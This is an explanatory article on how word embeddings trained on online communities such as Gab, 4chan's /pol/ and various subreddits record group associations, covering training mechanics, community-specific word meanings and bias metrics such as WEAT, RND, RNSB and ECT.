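# Bias in word embeddings trained on online communities, and how the choice of corpus changes what political and social words are associated with

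## What word embeddings are and what counts as bias in them

A word embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a word. A computer program learns these numbers from the words that occur near it in a body of text, the corpus. Because the program learns only from the corpus, the same word gets different numbers from different corpora. McIlroy-Young and Anderson (2019), in *From "Welcome New Gabbers" to the Pittsburgh Synagogue Shooting*, trained a model on posts from the social network Gab and compared it with a widely used model of Google News articles. The word "jew" lies nearest to slurs in the Gab model and nearest to mostly neutral words, such as "jewish", in the news model. Social scientists use such contrasts to study how a forum or a political movement talks about groups of people, while engineers have used the same vectors in software that sorts text. Both uses depend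 on what it means for two words to lie near each other and on what counts as bias.

### Words and their company

Linguists of the 1950s proposed that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, an idea now known as the distributional hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, illustrate it with the word "ongchoi". Someone who has never met the word, but who reads that ongchoi is delicious sauteed with garlic and superb over rice, will guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard turn up in the same sort of sentence. (It is water spinach.)

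A program can make a similar guess by counting. In the Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin print, "pie" occurs near "cherry" 442 times and "computer" occurs near it twice. For "digital" the two counts are 5 and 1,670, and for "information" they are 5 and 3,325. Each pair of counts is a vector with two dimensions, which one can draw as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two words' usage is, is the cosine of the angle between two such arrows:

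cos(*v*, *w*) = (*v*₁*w*₁ + *v*₂*w*₂) / (|*v*| × |*w*|), where |*v*| = √(*v*₁² + *v*₂²) is the length of the arrow.

For "digital" and "information", the top of the fraction is 5 × 5 + 1,670 × 3,325 = 5,552,775. The product of the lengths is about 5,552,781, so the cosine is just under 1. For "cherry" and "information", the top is 442 × 5 + 2 × 3,325 = 8,860 and the product of the lengths is about 1,469,667, so the cosine is 0.006. The arrows for "digital" and "information" point in almost the same direction, and the arrow for "cherry" is almost at a right angle to them. Common words have longer arrows, and dividing by the lengths removes that difference. For example, "information" occurs near "computer" about twice as often as "digital" does, but this doesn't affect the cosine.

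Cosine similarity runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). Vectors of raw counts never score below 0 because counts are never negative, but the vectors used in practice can. Programs such as word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) represent each word with a few hundred learned numbers instead of a long row of counts, and none of these numbers has a clear meaning on its own. A word's nearest neighbours are the words whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to its own, and listing them is the simplest way to see what a model has recorded.

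It is easy to read too much into nearness, though. "Coffee" and "cup" appear in similar contexts but are very different things. Zellig Harris, one of the linguists behind the distributional idea, pointed out that "bumped into a pole" can mean hitting a post or meeting a Polish person by chance.

Harris and the British linguist J. R. Firth, who wrote that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps", are usually cited together as the founders of this approach. *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) argues that their theories were rather different. Harris wanted to describe language from text alone, and assumed that the speech of a person or community is mostly consistent. Firth tied meaning to the situation in which people speak, and thought that each person moves between several "restricted languages", such as those of science, sport or politics, as their role changes.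 Brunila and LaViolette see dividing a corpus by online community and training a separate model on each part as one way to take Firth's situations into account. But the method still partly relies on Harris's assumption, because a model of one forum gives each word a single vector, as if all the members used it alike. The sociolinguist William Labov objected decades ago that even individual New Yorkers do not speak that consistently.

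### General models and community models

A community model is a word embedding trained only on text from one online community. Researchers often compare it with a general model, trained on broad text such as news, Wikipedia or web pages. Three common general models are word2vec vectors trained on Google News, GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and Gigaword (an archive of newswire), and GloVe vectors trained on Twitter. The table compares them with four models of subreddits, the topical message boards that make up Reddit. The sizes of the general models come from *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (Rozado, 2020). The subreddit figures come from *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit* (Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues, 2020), with word counts calculated here by multiplying the number of comments by the average comment length.

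| Corpus | Words of text | Distinct words | Numbers per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 100 billion | 3 million | 300 |
| Twitter | 27 billion | 1.2 million | 200 |
| Wikipedia and Gigaword | 6 billion | 400,000 | 300 |
| r/atheism | 332 million | 81,114 | 200 |
| r/The_Donald | 280 million | 117,060 | 200 |
| r/TheRedPill | 150 million | 59,712 | 200 |
| r/dating_advice | 82 million | 28,583 | 200 |

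The Google News corpus is more than 600 times the size of the one from r/TheRedPill, so differences between embeddings trained on them may partly reflect corpus size. The general models also differ in quality. On SimLex-999, a list of word pairs that people have rated for similarity, Rozado measured 0.45 for the Google News vectors and 0.15 for the Twitter ones.

General-purpose word embeddings are not necessarily neutral. Those trained on Google News, for example, reflect the language of journalists. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained replacements for the 2014 GloVe vectors in *A New Pair of GloVes*, partly because the old vectors have no entry for "covid". Of the roughly 220 billion words used to train one of the new models, 68.9 billion come from Reddit, so anyone who compares a subreddit with that model is using a baseline that is nearly a third Reddit.

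The communities differ widely in who joins them and what they allow. On Reddit, each subreddit has its own rules. Ferrer and colleagues describe r/TheRedPill, which had around 300,000 users in 2020, as part of the "manosphere", a loose group of misogynist communities whose members believe men are the disadvantaged sex. The larger r/dating_advice (908,000 members) removes sexist remarks and discourages pickup artists' jargon. r/atheism, with about 2.5 million members, welcomes any topic related to atheism and secular living. Donald Trump's supporters gathered on r/The_Donald from June 2015, and news outlets reported conspiracy theories and racist content there.

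/pol/, short for "Politically Incorrect", is a board on 4chan, and 8chan had a board of the same name. *4chan & 8chan embeddings* (Voué, De Smedt and De Pauw, 2020) calls both message-board sites largely unregulated. 4chan requires no account. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016) found that users of 4chan's /pol/ board were spread around the world and that hate speech was common in their posts. 4chan permanently deletes old threads, so researchers depend on archives such as the one in *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020), which has 134.5 million posts collected from June 2016 to November 2019. 8chan lost its service provider in August 2019 and came back as 8kun, without a /pol/ board.

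Gab works much like Twitter and forbids little beyond illegal pornography, spam, threats and terrorism. People banned from other platforms joined it. McIlroy-Young and Anderson describe its users as mostly members of the alt-right, a far-right movement. Their data cover 748,000 users and 30.5 million posts, about half of them reposts, up to October 2018.

Two other kinds of source, politically aligned wikis and party pages, are written by narrower groups of people. Volunteers write politically aligned wikis, such as the conservative Conservapedia and its critic RationalWiki, as encyclopedias with a declared point of view, and editors revert changes that stray from it. Party pages are political parties' public pages on sites such as Facebook. Party staff write the posts and can hide comments, but any account holder may reply, so the text can mix the party's own words with those of its supporters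 and opponents.

### Three things called bias

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language software, 54 of them on embeddings, and found that they used "bias" to mean very different things, often without explaining what was harmful about them or to whom. Even "racial bias" covered both distances between vectors, as in embeddings where names common among African Americans lie closer to unpleasant words than other names do, and how programs treat people, as when toxicity detectors rate tweets in African-American English as more offensive.

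"Bias" can mean three things here. The weakest is a regularity in usage, where a word appears in contexts more like those of words for one group than another. Ferrer and colleagues define bias in this sense, as the difference between a word's cosine similarity to words for women and to words for men. On r/TheRedPill, "casual" is among the adjectives most biased towards women, and "visionary" is among those most biased towards men. This definition involves no judgement about the association, which may be accurate. Rozado drew a line through the Google News space from male to female words and found that a profession's position on it tracks the real share of women in that profession.

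Bias can also mean a stereotype or prejudice about a group of people, which an association between words does not establish on its own. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017, compares two lists of target words, such as women's and men's names, by their closeness to two lists of attribute words, such as family and career. It detects morally neutral associations, such as a dislike of insects, as readily as racial ones. Its inventors reserve the word "stereotyped" for associations tied to parts of human culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, and cosine similarity does not show which those are. Vectors also don't show whether writers meant a sentence, quoted it or mocked it. Ferrer and colleagues found words about crime and violence closer to Islam than to Christianity on r/atheism, but they call the result suggestive rather than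 conclusive, because members discuss many religions and those discussions may shape the vectors. Rozado points out that standard word lists label both "sufferer" and "uncompassionate" as negative, so a group may lie close to negative words because writers pity it.

The remaining meaning of bias is a distortion in a later decision. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) takes it from Friedman and Nissenbaum, who in 1996 called computer systems biased when they "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. Showing this kind of bias requires a system and an outcome, such as a filter that deletes one group's harmless posts more often than another's, so an embedding alone is not enough. Researchers have often assumed that embeddings lead to such outcomes. Of the 146 papers that Blodgett and colleagues read, 30 gave unfair allocation of jobs, credit or the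 like as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to cite unmeasured later effects as justification.

Rozado shares the complaint about vagueness but would like one term for models that capture real differences between groups and another for models that get those differences wrong and do harm as a result. Blodgett and colleagues think that calling something bias is a moral judgement that authors should spell out, and that demeaning or stereotyped portrayals are harmful in their own right. An accurate association, such as the one between women and nursing, would count as a real difference under Rozado's proposal but could still be harmful under Blodgett and colleagues' view. Models trained on online communities are even harder to classify, because a model can accurately record a forum's usage even where the forum is wrong about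 the world.

Most studies of online communities fit fairly clearly under one meaning of bias. Those that compare a word's nearest neighbours in two corpora, or measure the distance between its vectors in two communities, are about usage. WEAT studies, and rankings of the words closest to women or to Muslims, measure usage and then interpret it as stereotype, so their conclusions depend on the interpretation as much as on the arithmetic. Studies of sentiment and hate speech classifiers are about distorted decisions, and their evidence is the errors a classifier makes on actual texts.

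### Where static vectors remain in use

The models described so far are static, meaning that each word has the same vector in every sentence. *Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (2025) gives the example of "lies", which has one vector whether someone lies on a bed or lies to deceive. Contextual models such as BERT compute a new vector for a word in each sentence. Language models that work this way, and the chatbots built on them, now dominate language processing and have replaced static vectors in translation and in most tasks where a word's meaning depends on its sentence.

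Static vectors are still used where a model must be small and fast, as Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*. The program looks words up in a table instead of running a large network, which suits a light text classifier. The table can still be large: theirs, with 2.06 million rows learned from Wikipedia, takes 2,468 megabytes, though they cut it to a third of that with no loss on their main tests of verb and noun similarity.

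Static embeddings are also still used to measure meaning, which is their most important use for studying communities. Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, argues that the models that predict text best are not necessarily the best for measuring meaning. A contextual vector mixes a word's meaning with syntax, punctuation and capitalization, and it changes from layer to layer, so a researcher must choose a layer and justify the choice. With static vectors, a researcher can average the vectors for a list of words, draw a line between the averages of two lists, and look up a word's nearest neighbours. Plisiecki acknowledges that a single static vector blends all of a word's senses. This is a serious limitation for political vocabulary, where the same word may be used as both a boast and an insult on the same board.

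Other recent work has kept static vectors for more practical reasons. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) uses GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and Gigaword because static vectors stay the same when the words of a text are shuffled, so shuffling changes only their order. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026), a study of New Zealand English online, used word2vec and lists the lack of contextual models as a limitation. Its method does not carry over directly to a model like BERT, and the study describes the computing resources needed to adapt such a model to one variety of English, let alone train one from scratch, as a substantial barrier.

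## How a community's usage gets into the vectors

Training a static model compresses every use of a word in the corpus into a single vector. Researchers' choices at each step affect which uses the vector reflects. The model that Voué and colleagues trained on 4chan and 8chan, and released partly to help software detect hate speech, illustrates most of these choices.

### From posts to word pairs

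Voué and colleagues collected over 30 million messages posted on the two sites' /pol/ boards between November 2013 and August 2019. About 90% came from 4chan, through an outside archive. No one archived 8chan, which regularly deleted old posts, so its 10% dates only from July and August 2019. The roughly 27 million 4chan messages are also a small sample, about a fifth the size of Papasavva and colleagues' archive, which covers a shorter period. Voué and colleagues do not explain how they chose them.

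They then removed web addresses and platform metadata, and converted everything to lowercase. Lowercasing gives "Jew" and "jew" the same vector, which makes sense on a board where people capitalise carelessly, but it also merges "US" with "us". They kept stop words (very common words such as "the" and "and"), which take up places in the window.

The window is the number of words on either side of a word that count as its context. With a window of 2, "liberal" in "she has a liberal arts degree" forms pairs with "has", "a", "arts" and "degree". Voué and colleagues used a window of 5. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues introduced the word2vec methods in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013). They gave nearby words more weight by drawing the window's width at random for each word, from 1 up to a maximum. With a maximum of 5, an adjacent word always counts and a word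 five places away counts one time in five.

Training usually discards many occurrences of very common words and leaves out very rare words entirely. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, discarded each occurrence of a word with probability 1 − √(*t*/*f*), where *f* is the word's share of the text and *t* is about 0.00001. This keeps about 3% of the occurrences of a word that makes up 1% of the text, and every occurrence of a word rarer than one in 100,000. They also dropped words that occurred fewer than five times. With a minimum like that, a forum's new nickname for an opponent may get no vector.

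### Predicting the neighbours

Word2vec starts by giving every word random numbers and then adjusts them. Each word has two vectors, one for when it is in the middle of the window and one for when it is part of another word's context. Researchers normally keep only the first.

The program can learn in two ways. Skip-gram uses the middle word to predict each of the words around it, and CBOW (continuous bag of words) uses the average of the surrounding words' vectors to predict the middle word. In *Efficient Estimation*, Mikolov and colleagues trained both on the same 320 million words, about as much text as r/atheism provides, and tested them on analogies. Skip-gram correctly answered 55% of the questions about meaning, such as "France is to Paris as Germany is to what?", and CBOW answered 24%. CBOW did slightly better on grammar, with 64% against 59%. *Exploiting Similarities among Languages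 for Machine Translation* (2013) also found that skip-gram works better when there is little text. Voué and colleagues used CBOW, which may not have been the best choice for studying what words mean on a board, although analogy tests are only a rough guide to that.

In its basic form, skip-gram maximises the average of log *p*(context word | middle word) over all the pairs in the corpus. Computing that probability exactly means comparing the middle word with the entire vocabulary, which is slow, so most people use negative sampling instead. For each real pair, the program draws *k* random words to make fake pairs, and it learns to tell the real pair from the fakes by maximising

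log σ(*w* · *c*) + log σ(−*w* · *c*₁) + … + log σ(−*w* · *c*ₖ)

Here *w* is the middle word's vector, *c* is the real context word's vector, and *c*₁ to *c*ₖ are the random words' vectors. The dot product *w* · *c* is the numerator of the cosine formula. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. In *Distributed Representations*, Mikolov and colleagues recommend a *k* of 5 to 20 for small corpora and 2 to 5 for large ones.

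### What the vectors converge on

In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what this procedure is really computing. Every real occurrence of a pair pushes its dot product up, and every fake occurrence pushes it down. If #(*w*, *c*) is the number of times the pair occurs, #(*w*) and #(*c*) are the numbers of pairs that contain each word, and |*D*| is the total number of pairs, then the program will produce about *k* × #(*w*) × #(*c*) / |*D*| fake copies. The two forces balance when

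e^(*w* · *c*) = real copies / fake copies

Taking logarithms gives *w* · *c* = PMI(*w*, *c*) − log *k*, where PMI is pointwise mutual information:

PMI(*w*, *c*) = log [ #(*w*, *c*) × |*D*| / (#(*w*) × #(*c*)) ]

PMI compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose two forums each yield a million word-context pairs, and "liberal" is equally common on both, as is "arts". People on forum A mostly discuss university courses, while those on forum B mostly discuss party politics.

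| | Forum A | Forum B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with "liberal" | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pairs with "arts" | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Joint occurrences expected by chance | 2 | 2 |
| Actual joint occurrences | 20 | 1 |
| PMI, in bits (base-2 logarithm) | 3.3 | −1 |
| Fake copies when *k* = 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Dot product that training aims for | ln(20/10) = 0.69 | ln(1/10) = −2.30 |

Training pulls the vector for "liberal" towards the context vector for "arts" on forum A and pushes it away on forum B. It also moves the vector towards or away from the vectors for other context words, so the two forums end up with different vectors for "liberal" even though both use the word equally often.

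Two words become neighbours when they have similar PMI values across many context words, as "liberal" and "progressive" might, so "liberal" and "arts" won't necessarily become nearest neighbours on forum A. Levy and Goldberg say that the idea that the training objective brings similar words together is an intuition, and that they know of no formal proof of it, but in practice it usually works. In the 4chan and 8chan model, the words nearest to a popular insult for men seen as weak or effeminate include "loser" and "weakling", each with a cosine similarity of 0.7, along with homophobic slurs.

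Levy and Goldberg's result is exact only if the vectors are long enough to fit every pair at once. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) later reached the same PMI formula without their assumptions, but real vectors still fit it only approximately. When Levy and Goldberg trained skip-gram on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia with *k* = 5, the result was 39% away from the best possible value of the objective with 100 numbers per word, and 7% away with 1,000. The method tolerates larger errors on rare pairs than on common ones, so a short vector loses mostly unusual combinations. The 4chan and 8chan model has 150 numbers per word. (It is a CBOW model, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to it, but it learns from the same windows.)

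Longer vectors need more training text to be useful. In *Efficient Estimation*, going from 300 to 600 numbers per word raised CBOW's analogy score from 23.2% to 24.0% with 24 million words of text, and from 45.9% to 50.4% with 783 million. Long vectors therefore add little when the corpus is a small forum.

GloVe, the other common method, first counts the number of times *X* that each word occurs near each other word. It then fits the vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a number for each word that accounts for how common it is, is close to log *X*. Common pairs get more weight, using min((*X*/100)^0.75, 1), so a pair that occurs once has about 3% of the weight of a pair that occurs 100 times. *Why So Down?* (2019) notes that GloVe ignores pairs that never occur. If the members of a forum never put two common words together, that absence has no direct effect on a GloVe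 model, while word2vec's fake pairs push the two words' vectors apart.

### Do communities really have their own meanings?

Any two corpora have different counts, so a difference between vectors does not by itself show that two communities mean different things by a word. Del Tredici and Fernández (2018), in *Semantic Variation in Online Communities of Practice*, tested this on three subreddits about programming, three about football, and a 50-million-word sample from across Reddit to represent general use.

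Two models trained separately cannot be compared number by number, because training starts from random values. Del Tredici and Fernández avoided this problem by training one model on all the communities. Each word had a shared vector, learned from all the text, and an adjustment for each community, and its vector in a community was the sum of the two. They then looked for words whose vectors were similar across the football subreddits but far from the general sample. They scored each word by taking its average similarity among the football subreddits, subtracting its average similarity to the general sample, and then subtracting both standard deviations. A word scores above zero only if the difference between the averages is larger than the two standard deviations combined.

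"Box" scored high in football, where it means the penalty area, and "scope" scored high in programming. A similar score identified words that only one community used differently. On the Manchester United subreddit, "army" means the club's fans.

To check that these differences mattered outside the vectors, they trained a program to predict the next word in each community's posts, then replaced the vectors of a few test words with those from elsewhere. For the ten football words with the highest scores, vectors from the general sample raised the program's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts) by a median of 40%, while vectors from another football subreddit raised it by only 2.4%. For the ten football words with the lowest positive scores, neither swap made a significant difference. A similar test supported the community-specific meanings in four of the six subreddits, but not in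 r/soccer or r/programming, which are larger and more general. This is good evidence that usage differs between communities, and can differ even when they share a topic, but six hobby forums are a small sample.

Lucy and Bamman (2021), in *Characterizing English Variation across Social Media Communities with BERT*, analyzed 80,000 comments from each of 474 subreddits. They used the contextual model BERT to group the occurrences of each word into senses, then checked whether a subreddit's most common sense of a word was unusual on Reddit as a whole. In r/elitedangerous, a forum for a space game, a "python" is a type of ship. In r/libertarian, "nap" stands for the non-aggression principle. A static model trained on all of Reddit would blend that sense with the word's usual meaning, a short sleep.

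Lucy and Bamman checked their scores against the glossaries that some subreddits publish for newcomers. About 31% of the glossary words that they could score scored in the top 2% of all words. The method made some mistakes, such as grouping "spawn", a word for children in r/childfree, with the video game term. Communities with more distinctive language tended to have more active and more loyal users, and these features predicted distinctiveness better than topic did.

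Noble and Bernardy (2022), in *Conditional Language Models for Community-Level Linguistic Variation*, used an approach that does not depend on individual words. They trained language models on messages from 510 subreddits and gave some of them a vector of 16 numbers identifying the community. The vector improved perplexity by only about 4% overall, but the gains varied a lot. Subreddits for a particular game, team or subculture benefited most, and general ones such as r/relationships and r/advice benefited least. Some of the improvement has little to do with meaning. One of the largest gains was in r/friendsafari, where people arrange to play together and write in a fixed format.

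The community vectors also partly matched vectors that other researchers had built only from who posts where. The language in subreddits that share members tends to be similar. But the language in r/exmormon and r/Catholicism was also similar, even though the two have different members with very different attitudes to their churches. People who disagree about a subject still need many of the same words to discuss it, so similar language is weak evidence of similar opinions.

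People also change how they write to suit their audience. *Using word embeddings to analyse audience effects and individual differences* (2023) compared r/Mommit, r/Daddit and the mixed-gender r/Parenting. On r/Parenting, mothers and fathers discussed a similarly wide range of topics, although fathers put more emphasis on educational and family advice. Discussion in the single-gender subreddits was more focused, and mothers on r/Mommit wrote about medical care, sleep, potty training and food. High self-monitors, who adjust their behaviour to the situation, kept more closely to a subreddit's usual topics, especially on r/Parenting. Embeddings trained on r/Mommit therefore reflect how mothers write to other mothers there, and the same women may write differently elsewhere.

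### Whose usage counts

Standard word2vec and GloVe training doesn't account for who wrote each word. In the example above, one enthusiast who posts about liberal arts colleges 20 times has the same effect on forum A's vectors as 20 members who each mention them once. Lucy and Bamman avoided this by counting each sense once per user. Within a community, they found no meaningful link between how much a person posts and how likely that person is to use its special vocabulary. Loyalty mattered more. In 93% of the subreddits, users who wrote at least half of their comments there were more likely than others to use words in the community's own sense.

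Community-specific meanings may also belong to a minority. Del Tredici and Fernández found that fewer members of a subreddit used words with a meaning specific to it than used other words. They suggest, but did not test, that the most committed fans may use some of these words, such as "army", to signal their identity. An unusual vector in a community's model may therefore reflect how its most committed members use a word, not how the typical member does.

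Moderators and archives also affect what is in the corpus. Noble and Bernardy left out deleted comments. Lucy and Bamman note that comments stay in the data if users delete them after the archive has copied them. The training data for a strictly moderated subreddit can therefore include removed posts, depending on when the archive copied them. On r/dating_advice, which removes sexist remarks, including them could considerably change the associations of words for women.

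Quoted text may come from people outside the community. When members paste an opponent's sentence to mock it, the program counts its words like any others. Noble and Bernardy removed block quotes, but Voué and colleagues list no such step. Reposts, which are common on Gab, have a similar effect, since a corpus that keeps them counts the same sentence each time someone shares it.

### Tracing an association back to documents

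Because GloVe learns from a table of counts, researchers can work out which documents produced an association. The table for a corpus is the sum of the tables for its documents, so removing a document means subtracting its counts. Retraining the model after each subtraction would take far too long. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) instead estimate how the word vectors would change, using a formula that holds the rest of the model fixed. They need to do this only for the words in the bias test.

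"Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings" (Brunet et al., 2019) estimates how removing documents from a corpus would change the associations in the resulting vectors. Brunet and colleagues applied the method to Simple English Wikipedia and to 20 years of *New York Times* articles. One Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measured how much closer science words are to male words, and arts words to female words. To check the estimates, they removed sets of documents, retrained the models and measured the association again. They removed sets because the effect of a single document is too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs. The predictions matched the results closely (*r*² of at least 0.985), although they understated the change when a removal reversed the association.

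A small number of documents accounted for much of the effect. Removing ten Wikipedia articles reduced it by 40%, and removing 1,000 *Times* articles, or 0.07% of that corpus, reversed it. The same articles mattered for word2vec, where removing the 10,000 most influential, less than 1% of the corpus, cut the score from 1.35 to 0.11. Removing random sets of articles almost never made a significant difference.

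Most of the influential articles were unsurprising. Those that strengthened the association included obituaries of male scientists and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men. One that weakened it was about the glass ceiling for women in astronomy. But some of the most influential articles used synonyms instead of the test's own science or arts words. They still had an effect because vectors depend on shared contexts as well as direct pairings. Searching a forum for posts that mention women and art together would therefore miss some of the posts that contribute to the association between them.

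Brunet and colleagues also found that when they removed documents, the vectors of rare words in the test lists, such as "hers", moved much more than those of common words. A few texts can change a rare word's vector, which then affects the average for its whole list. Forums may be more vulnerable to this than newspapers, because bots and users often post the same text many times. When Lucy and Bamman sampled comments to identify word senses, they dealt with this repetition by ignoring a comment if the same words around the target word appeared ten or more times. A researcher who builds a community model could remove duplicates and check how often each test word occurs before interpreting its associations.

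## Measuring associations within one community's model

A word's nearest neighbours show how a forum uses that one word. To check whether a forum links men with power and women with looks, a researcher needs a numerical measure that compares the two groups. Several exist, and all start from lists of words that stand for the groups.

### Scoring one word against two groups

The simplest measure compares a word with two centroids. A centroid is the average of the vectors in a list. Ferrer and colleagues averaged the vectors of eight words for women ("sister", "female", "woman", "girl", "daughter", "she", "hers" and "her") and of the eight matching words for men. They then gave each word *w* an association score:

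score(*w*) = cos(*w*, *c*₁) − cos(*w*, *c*₂)

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the centroids of the first and second groups. A positive score means the forum uses the word in contexts more like the first group's. Scores can range from −2 to 2, but real ones are much smaller. Even the strongly biased r/TheRedPill adjectives "casual" and "visionary" score only 0.224 (towards women) and 0.265 (towards men).

An alternative is to take the cosine with each listed word first and average afterwards:

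*s*(*w*) = average of cos(*w*, *a*) over list *A* − average of cos(*w*, *b*) over list *B*

The centroid score and the average-cosine score can favour different groups if the word vectors on one list are more scattered than those on the other. Averaging scattered vectors produces a short centroid, and the cosine ignores its length. Suppose that every word's vector has length 1, and that a word has a cosine of 0.30 with the first group's centroid, which has length 0.5, and 0.25 with the second group's centroid, which has length 0.8. The centroid score favours the first group by 0.05. The average cosines are 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 and 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, so the average-cosine score favours the second group by 0.05.

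The choice of formula often makes little difference. Ferrer and colleagues also tried a measure called direct bias, which scores words by their position along a line between the two genders. On r/TheRedPill, the two measures' lists of the 300 adjectives most biased towards women had about 277 in common, and the overlap was slightly larger for men.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled WEAT on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts such as "female" and "family". (The journal *Science* published the paper in 2017.) WEAT uses the second formula above to score each target word against the attribute lists *A* and *B*. It then combines the scores for the target lists *X* and *Y* into two numbers:

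test statistic = sum of *s* over *X* − sum of *s* over *Y*

effect size = (average of *s* over *X* − average of *s* over *Y*) / standard deviation of *s* over all the target words

Here is an example with four target words, one attribute word on each side, and invented cosines.

| Target word | Cosine with "career" | Cosine with "family" | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
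| Paul | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Amy | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Lisa | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.10 |

The test statistic is 0.30 − (−0.30) = 0.60. The group averages are 0.15 and −0.15, and the standard deviation of the four scores is 0.158, so the effect size is 0.30 / 0.158 = 1.90. The maximum effect size is 2, which requires all names within each group to have the same score.

A permutation test then estimates how likely such a gap is to arise by chance. It recalculates the test statistic for each of the six ways to divide the four names into two pairs, giving 0.60, 0.20, 0, 0, −0.20 and −0.60. Only the real division reaches 0.60, so the p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. (The published formula counts only divisions with a larger statistic than the real one, which would give an implausible p-value of 0 here.) Four names can't produce a significant result, however strong the association is. *Measuring Bias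 in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) notes more generally that a large effect size does not guarantee significance. With eight words on each target list, there are 12,870 divisions, and the p-value can be as low as 0.00008.

The effect size shows how cleanly the two lists separate, but only the raw scores show how far apart they are. If all the scores in the table were ten times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.90, because the standard deviation would shrink too. The p-value depends on the number of words, not the number of people who wrote the text. As Caliskan and colleagues put it, the "subjects" in their experiments are words. A p-value of 0.01 on a forum is therefore no evidence that most members share the association.

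In GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, Caliskan and colleagues found an effect size of 1.81 for the association of men's names with career and women's names with family. The effect sizes were 1.06 for maths against arts and 1.24 for science against arts. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) recommends reporting the p-value alongside the effect size, because the effect size alone could be an accident of how the vectors are spread out. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) urges more caution, citing a 2019 proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

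### Distances, sentiment and rankings

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, used straight-line distances instead of angles. Their measure, relative norm distance (RND), takes a list of neutral words *m*, such as occupations, and adds up

RND = Σ ( |*m* − *v*₁| − |*m* − *v*₂| )

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the centroids of the two groups. A negative total means that the neutral words lie closer to the first group. Between two vectors of length 1, the distance is √(2 − 2 cos), so a cosine of 0.5 gives 1.00 and a cosine of 0.4 gives 1.10. A higher cosine always means a shorter distance, and the scores in eight comparisons that Garg and colleagues report had correlations of at least 0.97 with scores from a cosine version.

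RND scores have also been compared with data from outside the text. For occupations in the Google News vectors, the share of women in the job explained 41% of the variation in scores, and people's ratings of how stereotypically female the job is explained 66%. In a regression that included both, only the ratings remained significant. This suggests that the scores reflect stereotypes more than employment figures, at least in a general model. Forums rarely have census-like data for a similar check.

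Relative negative sentiment bias (RNSB) handles more than two groups at once. Sweeney and Najafian, in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, start by training a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on the vectors of words that a sentiment lexicon lists as positive or negative. They then use it to predict how likely each identity term, such as a nationality, is to be a negative word. Dividing each probability by their total gives shares *p*ᵢ that add up to 1. With *t* terms, the score is

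RNSB = Σ *p*ᵢ × ln(*p*ᵢ × *t*)

The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the shares are from equal. Suppose the classifier gives one religion a probability of 0.9 and three others 0.3 each. The shares are 0.50 for the first and 0.17 for each of the others, and the score is 0.14. If it gives all four religions 0.9, the score is 0, so a forum that despised every religion equally would look fair. For nationalities, Sweeney and Najafian measured 0.62 in GloVe, 0.19 in the Google News vectors and 0.01 in ConceptNet, whose vectors draw partly on curated sources. Because training the classifier is partly random, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) trained it ten times and averaged the scores.

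The embedding coherence test (ECT) compares rankings. In *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, Dev and Phillips (2019) ranked a list of professions by closeness to the centroid of words for men, ranked them again for women, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical. Higher scores mean less bias, the reverse of WEAT (*Diachronic Analysis of German Parliamentary Proceedings*, 2021). GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia scored 0.798. When Dev and Phillips removed the part of every vector that lay along the line between the genders, the score rose to 0.996. The WEAT effect size fell only from 1.62 to 1.23, so vectors that look almost perfect on one measure can still look quite biased on another.

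RND and ECT each miss a kind of bias that the other detects. If engineering jobs lie closer to men and nursing jobs lie closer to women by the same amount, the differences cancel and RND is 0, but ECT is low because the two rankings differ. If every job lies closer to men by the same amount, ECT is a perfect 1, but RND is large.

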